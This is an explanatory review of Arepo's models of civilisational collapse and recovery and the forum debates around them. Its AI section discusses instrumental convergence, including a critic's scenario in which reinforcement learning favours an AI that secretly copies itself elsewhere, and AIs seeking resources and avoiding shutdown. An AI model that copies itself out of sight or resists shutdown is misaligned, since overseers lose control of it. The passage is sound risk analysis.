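The 0.16 and the 0.96 both come from researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who answered off the cuff. One gave later civilisations the same odds as ours. The other gave us a 39% chance of moving straight from the present time of perils to lasting safety, but gave later civilisations none. This researcher also thought that half of all industrial societies would die out before reaching a time of perils. Six people are far too few to represent informed opinion, but the spread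 of their answers shows that the model's structure hardly constrains the result.

Arepo called the simple calculator "a blunt instrument". It uses a single set of probabilities for every future time of perils, so the user must enter an average over all of them. The right average depends on how many collapses to expect, which depends on the probabilities entered. Arepo recommended the tool mainly for comparing strong differences of opinion and for checking whether a conclusion still holds under different assumptions. The calculator stores each user's inputs in the web address, which makes them easy to share.

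### The full calculator

The Python version combines the decay model with the perils-focused one and has about 65 required parameters, most of which control the shape of a few kinds of curve. Arepo admitted to not understanding all the parameters and suggested adjusting the graphs until they looked right.

Within a time of perils, the main curves show how the yearly chance of extinction, collapse or settling another planet changes as progress years add up. Each curve is S-shaped, staying low at first, climbing as the relevant technology spreads, and then levelling off. Under Arepo's pessimistic inputs, the yearly chance of man-made extinction begins to rise 15 progress years after 1945 and levels off at about 0.054%. A fall to industrial technology is possible from the start, and its yearly chance levels off at about 0.56%. Arepo put us in progress year 71 rather than 79 to allow for years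 of stagnation.

Smaller setbacks move a civilisation back along these curves. The pessimistic inputs include a 5.7% chance each year of losing some progress, usually only a little. Arepo wasn't sure how strongly to favour small losses over large ones and warned that the choice could profoundly affect the results. One option made large setbacks almost impossible, while another made them so common that we should have seen many since 1945. In fact, world GDP has almost never fallen by more than two years' worth of growth in that time. Arepo averaged the two options.

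Each reboot also lengthens the S-curves. In the pessimistic inputs, they become 3.5 times as long each time, so people spend much longer with dangerous technology before they can settle other planets.

Once they do settle other planets, the risk falls with each new settlement. For extinction, with n self-sustaining settlements,

risk = a × (1 − b)^(n − 2)

where a is the risk with two settlements and b is the share by which each further settlement reduces it. The user can also set a minimum risk, which Arepo left at zero. Arepo's pessimistic values were a = 0.12 and b = 0.45, so the risk is 12% with two settlements, 6.6% with three and about 2% with five.

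This detail makes the calculator slow. Each time of perils can have up to thousands of progress years, and a civilisation can move from any one of them to any other. With the 3,000 years Arepo used, each civilisation has about nine million pairs of years, and a run could take several minutes or longer on their 2019 laptop. That is bearable for a single estimate but a serious handicap for a model built on guesses, because the natural way to handle guesses is to run the model thousands of times with varied inputs. Arepo thought this would be practically impossible for most users.

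The user also has to install the code and edit a parameter file, though Arepo offered to run it for anyone who sent in their numbers. Arepo had written few automated tests, so anyone who changes the code could easily introduce errors without noticing.

### Three sets of answers

Arepo published a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario, and Denkenberger supplied his own inputs while reviewing a draft. The collapse figures here are for the first reboot, while the simple calculator's are for an average reboot.

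| Inputs | Chance of becoming interstellar now | Relative cost of a fall to preindustrial | Relative cost of a fall to industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Arepo, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Arepo said the pessimistic case was closer to their best guess. They meant the optimistic case to resemble what longtermists seem to believe, that rebuilding would be fairly easy, at least the first time. All the inputs are guesses. Arepo described such numbers as "pulled out of one's butt", but argued that it is better to break a big guess into smaller ones that people can dispute separately.

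In the pessimistic case, as in the simple calculator, most of the damage comes after recovery. A civilisation thrown back to preindustrial technology would need about 11,100 years to regain industry, with a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 82,000 a year. Its chance of surviving that long is

(1 − 1/82,000)^11,100 ≈ 0.87

That is a fairly small loss for so long a wait. About four-fifths of the total loss comes from the drop between our chance of 0.38 and the 0.25 that the next civilisation would have on entering its own time of perils. The second reboot would enter with a chance of 0.12, the third with 0.04 and the fourth with 0.01.

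Some of the drop from 0.38 to 0.25 comes from losing progress we have already made. But in another of Arepo's runs, losing 20 years of progress lowered our chance by only 0.013, so the slower development of later civilisations is probably the main cause. A critic who wanted to lower the 0.44 figure would do best to challenge the 3.5-fold stretch.

### A great-power war and Covid

The full calculator can also handle events much smaller than a collapse. Arepo represented a great-power war without nuclear weapons as the loss of ten years of progress, which gave a relative cost of 0.019 in the pessimistic scenario and 0.0015 in the optimistic one. They also modelled the war as a burst of progress in harmful technologies, which gave 0.012 and 0.0009. They weren't sure whether these were two descriptions of the same harm or two harms to add together.

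At a relative cost of 0.019, preventing a war that would otherwise certainly happen is worth as much as removing a 1.9% chance of extinction. That is nearly all the extinction risk that Metaculus users expected before 2100.

Arepo assumed that a world without Covid would be one year further on and would develop technology slightly faster. With the pessimistic inputs, avoiding Covid would have raised the chance of becoming interstellar by 0.0013, a relative gain of 0.0033.

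The published optimistic ratio appears to be ten times too large. Arepo gives a gain of 0.00011V and a ratio of 0.0016, but 0.00011 / 0.70 is about 0.00016. The result from Denkenberger's inputs has the opposite sign to Arepo's two. Read literally, it means that avoiding Covid would have slightly harmed our prospects. This could be a typing error, or it could be a real output, since faster progress also brings dangerous technology sooner.

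### When work on collapse wins

If a collapse is r times as bad as extinction, spending on preventing it does more good when each dollar lowers the chance of collapse by more than 1/r times as much as it would lower the chance of extinction. At the pessimistic 0.44, the threshold is about 2.3, so if a million dollars could lower either the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or the chance of a fall to preindustrial life by 3 in 100,000, the second would do more good. The threshold is about 5.9 at the optimistic 0.17 and 3.7 at Denkenberger's 0.27. For a fall only to industrial technology, it ranges from about 2.9 in the pessimistic case to about 50 in the optimistic one.

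Thresholds of 2 to 6 could plausibly be met, because lesser catastrophes may be several times as likely as extinction, which leaves more probability to remove. The pessimistic inputs make a fall to industrial technology about ten times as likely as direct extinction in a mature time of perils. Arepo found that removing man-made extinction risk from every time of perils raises our chance of becoming interstellar from 0.384 to 0.393. Removing the risk of falling to industrial technology in the present one raises it from 0.384 to 0.500, a gain nearly thirteen times as large.

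That comparison leaves out the extinction risk that remains after people settle other planets. Removing that risk as well would raise the chance to 0.557. On these inputs, then, extinction still does more damage overall, but most of that damage comes later than the dangers funders work on now. The inputs also don't account for AI separately, and someone who expects it to be the main threat this century would enter a much higher extinction risk for the present time of perils.

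Arepo promised a final post in the series that would explore the surprising implications of their own numbers and of any that readers sent in. That post does not appear to have come out.

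## 2024 to 2026: disputes over extinction odds, recovery and AI

Vasco Grilo, whose inputs to the simple calculator gave the smallest loss from collapse, also wrote a long criticism of the 2024 post. Grilo had thought the series valuable about a year and a half earlier but now doubted that it was. Leaving advanced AI aside, Grilo thought a disaster was astronomically unlikely to kill everyone, and that another intelligent species would probably evolve if one did.

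Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about 6 in a trillion from nuclear war, 2 in 100 trillion from asteroids and 3 in 100 trillion from supervolcanoes. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century. That is about 1.7 million times Grilo's figure for the same period, though Ord's also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Arepo replied that they distrusted single estimates for events about which we have almost no information. Grilo answered that a range would make little difference, because the 90th percentile of a probability can't be more than ten times its mean. This is true of the arithmetic mean, but Grilo had calculated the nuclear figure with a geometric mean, which a single very low estimate can greatly lower. For example, the geometric mean of 1 in a million and 1 in a quintillion is 1 in a trillion, while their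 arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2 million.

To reach an overall probability as low as Grilo's, you would have to think there is less than a 1-in-170,000 chance that the true annual risk is one in a million, which is a lot of confidence to have about a kind of war that has never happened.

Arepo's main reply was that a disaster can ruin our prospects without killing everyone. It could leave people exposed to natural dangers for thousands of years. It could also leave later civilisations so short of fuel and metals that they have dangerous biotechnology for millennia before they can return to the Moon. Grilo and Arepo were partly addressing different questions. By "full recovery" Grilo meant getting back to our present position with roughly our present chances, while Arepo thought regaining modern technology might be fairly easy and going beyond it very hard.

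### Would intelligence evolve again?

Grilo's estimate for a new intelligent species starts from the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Grilo took 66 million years as the average wait for another such catastrophe, and also as the average time intelligence would take to evolve if no catastrophe interrupted it. Each was then equally likely to come first, so Grilo doubled the expected wait for intelligence to 132 million years. If Earth stays habitable for another T million years, the chance that no such species evolves in time is

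exp(−T / 132)

With T = 1,000, this gives 0.0513%.

The doubling is a mistake that makes Grilo's estimate too pessimistic. The formula assumes that intelligence is equally likely to evolve in any year, so a second catastrophe would not set back any progress and the average wait would still be 66 million years.

Arepo thought that Earth would become uninhabitable for intelligent life much sooner, in perhaps 100 to 500 million years. In their 2025 essay they used about 600 million. Neither of them put these dates into the formula, but they make a large difference:

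| Habitable time left (million years) | Chance of no new species, 132-million-year average | With a 66-million-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 22% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 600 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.00003% |

Both averages rest on a single case, which is a bigger problem than the choice of date. Arepo pointed out that human intelligence might have been a fluke. On one theory, it arose through sexual selection because clever people attracted mates, which might not happen in another species. If there is a 10% chance that intelligence was an accident that won't recur, the chance of no successor is at least 10%, however long Earth lasts. Grilo thought there was too little evidence to choose between such theories and preferred to go by how long the change took last time. But only an intelligent species can time its own evolution, so we would find intelligence in our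 past even if it almost never evolved.

A successor species would also have to get through its own time of perils. Arepo suggested modelling this by replacing the "preindustrial" state in the cyclical model with one in which humans are extinct and new intelligence is evolving. Fossil fuels might build up again for the new species, but only once at best. Uranium would not come back, and phosphorus scattered over the seabed might never again be worth mining. Arepo also thought the new species less likely to share our values, but Grilo saw no reason to expect its values to be worse than ours.

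### Two rare disasters in a row

Grilo argued that the prospect of repeated collapse hardly matters, because losing everything would take at least two disasters. If each has an astronomically small probability, the chance of both is that probability squared.

Squaring is right only if the second disaster is as unlikely after the first as it is today. Otherwise, the chance of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and Arepo argues that this conditional chance is large. If a collapse has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, and there is then a 40% chance that civilisation never reaches the stars, the combined chance is 1 in 2,500, whereas squaring gives 1 in a million.

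Grilo argued more convincingly that the first disaster has to be reasonably plausible for any of this to matter. A relative cost measures how bad a collapse would be, so it gives no reason to spend money on one that almost certainly won't happen. Grilo estimated about a 3-in-a-million chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war would kill half the world's people before 2050, and noted that pandemics leave buildings and machines standing. But the nuclear estimate leaves out the bombs' direct damage, and Grilo admitted they had not written about permanent collapse in depth. Arepo said that the more they thought about permanent collapse, the more likely it seemed to them.

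### Worse values after a war

David Denkenberger's worry about totalitarianism and AI with worse values after a nuclear war would apply even if nobody lost industry. Allowing for it means letting V change. If the civilisation that eventually became interstellar had only a fraction q of the value it would otherwise have had, the formula for a fall to state S would become

relative cost = 1 − q × P(S) / P(now)

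On Denkenberger's own inputs, a non-nuclear great-power war that sets technology back ten years has a relative cost of 0.0019. If the war also made the eventual interstellar civilisation 1% less valuable, that would add about 0.01, five times as much. If a catastrophe returned people to preindustrial life, a 20% loss in the eventual civilisation's value would raise the relative cost from 0.27 to about 0.42.

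Nobody in the exchange estimated q. Arepo kept the quality of life constant in their 2025 essay too, but noted that one might expect it to be worse after a catastrophe, which would mostly strengthen their conclusions.

### A simpler model in 2025

By October 2025, Arepo had boiled the argument down to three quantities. In *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, r is the yearly risk of collapse and N is the number of years a civilisation needs to get from dangerous technology to settling other stars. The third is "friction", f, the factor by which each collapse multiplies that time because earlier civilisations have taken the easiest resources. The kth civilisation's chance of getting through without a collapse is

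(1 − r)^(N × f^(k − 1))

Our own chance is better than this, because we have already survived 80 of the N years.

With a 0.1% yearly risk and N = 120, our civilisation has a 96% chance. The second civilisation has an 84% chance if friction is 1.4, 62% if it is 4, and 15% if it is 16. Arepo loosely based the friction values on how much energy different sources return for the energy put in. At 1.4, nuclear power or leftover machinery might make up for most of the missing fuel. At 16, a society might have to rely mainly on solar power with no gains in efficiency. Arepo thought the true value could be well above 16 and found it hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude.

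With friction at 16, the loss from a collapse is (0.96 − 0.15) / 0.96, or about 0.84 of the loss from extinction. At low friction this method overstates the loss, because it ignores the third and later civilisations. For example, with a 0.3% yearly risk, N = 155 and friction of 1.4, our chance of getting through is 80% and the second civilisation's is 52%, so the relative loss is 0.35. If every collapse led to a recovery and a further attempt, the overall chances would be about 97% now and 84% after one collapse, and the relative loss would be 0.13. It would be higher if recovery were less certain.

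The essay also overstates the harm of mild friction. Arepo says friction of 1.4 would leave the fifth civilisation as badly off as friction of 16 leaves the second, but under the formula that would not happen until the ninth.

The yearly risks are doubtful too. Arepo took 0.1% and 0.3% from published forecasts, and got a higher figure of 1.6% mainly from nuclear near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. These figures are mostly the odds of a war or pandemic, either of which could happen without ending industrial civilisation.

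Arepo argued that faster technological progress could be worth some extra risk, because it shortens the time of perils. In the example with a 0.3% yearly risk, that period has 75 years left. Cutting that to 55 would make up for a rise in the yearly risk to 0.4%.

The essay shared second place among 67 entries in a forum competition, according to *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*. MacAskill, Greaves and the philosopher David Thorstad were among the judges.

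Michael Dickens, another forum writer, agreed that the subject needed more work but still thought extinction mattered more. He also criticised the parable that gives the essay its name, in which people live off a very tall apple tree and need ever longer ladders as they pick the lower branches bare. Dickens objected that the parable shows why it might be hard to rebuild the ladders, whereas Arepo mainly claims that progress will still be harder after people have rebuilt them. Arepo accepted the point.

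### Where advanced AI fits

The calculators treat most dangers as yearly risks that recur in every civilisation. Arepo thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, didn't fit this pattern. It would either kill everyone or make civilisation permanently safe soon after it arrived, or do neither and be a powerful new tool that people could also use as a weapon.

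A yearly risk is misleading here. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI brings a single 10% chance of extinction. Spreading this evenly over a century-long time of perils gives the right total for us. But a later civilisation that took 350 years to get through this period would face a 31% chance in the model, although it too would have to survive the arrival of AGI only once.

Arepo wanted to fix this by splitting every state into a pre-AGI and a post-AGI version. Once a civilisation had survived AGI, its extinction risk from AI would be much lower in all later times of perils, and it could no longer jump straight from a time of perils to lasting safety. They left these states out of the first release but suggested workarounds. Users could raise the extinction risk in the middle and later years of only the present time of perils, or at the start of the multiplanetary state. Users could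 also run the model with and without extra extinction risk and attribute part of the difference to AGI.

In a later comment, collected in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, Arepo suggested the easier method of treating the simple calculator's "multiplanetary" state as "post-AGI". This lets a user enter the chances of reaching AGI and of what happens next, but it removes the separate step of settling other planets.

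Grilo had also objected that AI might replace us with something just as valuable. Arepo said that the calculators already allow for this, since a user who would welcome such a future can count it as reaching the interstellar state. Grilo still thought it would be bad if AI killed everyone in the next few years, because there would be no time to plan a good transition.

In the 2025 essay, Arepo accepted that their argument would be irrelevant if AGI arrived within not much more than a decade, caused extinction if it went badly and solved all our other problems if it went well. AI has advanced so quickly since the calculators came out that AGI arriving that soon looks much more plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2024. An earlier arrival also leaves less time for anything else to go wrong first. At a yearly collapse risk of 0.3%, the risk over ten years is only about 3%.

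When Dickens asked which assumptions would put other catastrophes ahead of AI, Arepo gave a rough calculation. They assumed a yearly risk of collapse of 1% to 2%, which they said came to 20% to 35% over 10 to 20 years, and a fall of at least 10% in humanity's long-run chances after a collapse. Multiplying the two gives a loss of at least 2% to 3.5%. Arepo thought this was well above the more conservative estimates of AI risk and well below the most pessimistic ones.

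The low end of their range is too high, since a 1% yearly risk is about 10% over ten years. More importantly, the essay's published forecasts gave yearly risks of only 0.1% to 0.3%. Over 20 years, with the same 10% fall, those imply a loss of 0.2% to 0.6%. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. Ranking collapse above AI would therefore require a much larger fall in our prospects after a collapse, or a much lower estimate of the danger from AI.

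### Doubts about AI doom

Arepo has argued for a lower estimate. In one comment they wrote that the classic arguments about existential risk and AI doom were nowhere near the standard of economics, and cited economists who vigorously disagree with those arguments. In another thread, Geoffrey Miller claimed that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think it is to destroy humanity. Arepo saw no evidence for this. Miller narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and safety, and Arepo replied that people who had barely thought about the subject start near zero, so their concern could hardly do anything but rise at first, but needn't keep rising as they learn more.

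In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticised one of the main arguments for expecting an AI takeover. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would seek many of the same things to help achieve them, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Arepo argued that the idea is too vague to yield clear predictions and that, on its best reading, it predicts AI behaviour badly. Arepo said they were not an expert and had recently spent 200 to 300 hours studying technical AI safety.

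In the discussion that followed, Arepo noted that Bostrom, in his paper on the idea, sometimes writes that agents "will" pursue these goals and sometimes that they are "likely" to. They also argued that today's language models mostly behave harmlessly, with limited ambitions and little concern about being shut down. A critic replied that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, would favour an AI that secretly copied itself elsewhere, since the copy could help it earn almost any reward. Arepo answered that no training reward could capture the complexity of the real world, and that evolution also rewards success without making every organism ruthless.

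These replies weaken the claim that almost any capable AI would seek power. They do less to rule out the possibility that some would, and one might be enough for a takeover. Harmless behaviour in everyday use is also weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with a long task and wide access to computers.

A few months before Arepo, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, made the narrower claim that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes it in a strong enough form to support the argument that AIs will seize power. Accepting this would be a reason to lower an estimate of AI risk, even for someone who thinks the thesis is coherent.

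Arepo also disputed a forum user's claim that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify the EA movement's current spending on it. The user had argued that an expected-value calculation already accounts for what the money could have done elsewhere. Arepo answered that the result also depends on how likely such AI is to come later, the yearly risk of other catastrophes and how much harm those would do in the long run. Nobody can do the calculation without the last two, so the 10% figure alone can't show that the spending is justified.

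### Can one number be a best guess?

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni raised a difficulty for any model of this kind by arguing against forcing our beliefs about the far future into precise probabilities. We can't foresee most of the effects of our actions, and there may be no good reason to choose one number over many others. If so, we may be unable to tell whether an action improves the far future at all.

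Arepo replied that every belief is arbitrary at some level and that a probability need only be as precise as the decision requires. They were happy to count completely unknown effects as zero on balance. They argued that precise expected values work well in short-term decisions, and saw no difference in principle for long-term ones.

There is at least a large practical difference, because forecasters can check short-term predictions and learn from their mistakes, but nobody will find out in time whether a guess about the fourth civilisation was any good. Arepo's reply is also in tension with their answer to Grilo, whose single estimates they distrusted for lack of information. They accepted that a distribution is sometimes better than a single number, which reduces the tension, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

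### Other moves away from extinction

Other longtermists have also questioned the focus on extinction. In March 2025, during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, users debated whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. Preventing a collapse doesn't clearly belong to either option, because it doesn't necessarily save humanity from immediate extinction, and Arepo sees its main benefit as a better chance of reaching the stars rather than a better life there.

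MacAskill and Assadi's argument against maxipok, Bostrom's rule about avoiding existential catastrophe, came from the research group Forethought and belongs on the second side of that debate. So does Michelle Hutchinson's May 2026 post on longtermists' falling focus on extinction. Both focus more on how good a surviving future would be than on whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. Arepo commented that treating extinction as special was at first a useful rule of thumb for choosing causes, but that two decades later it was no longer a valid reason to focus on extinction. There is no evidence that Forethought or Hutchinson took their views from Arepo.

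Arepo has disagreed with MacAskill about how much room is left to improve our chances of survival. MacAskill suggested that we may be closer to the "ceiling" on survival than to the ceiling on the quality of the future, and cited forecasts that put the risk of extinction this century at about 1% to 4%. Those figures imply at least a 96% chance of surviving until 2100, but Arepo's pessimistic inputs imply only a 38% chance of ever becoming interstellar.
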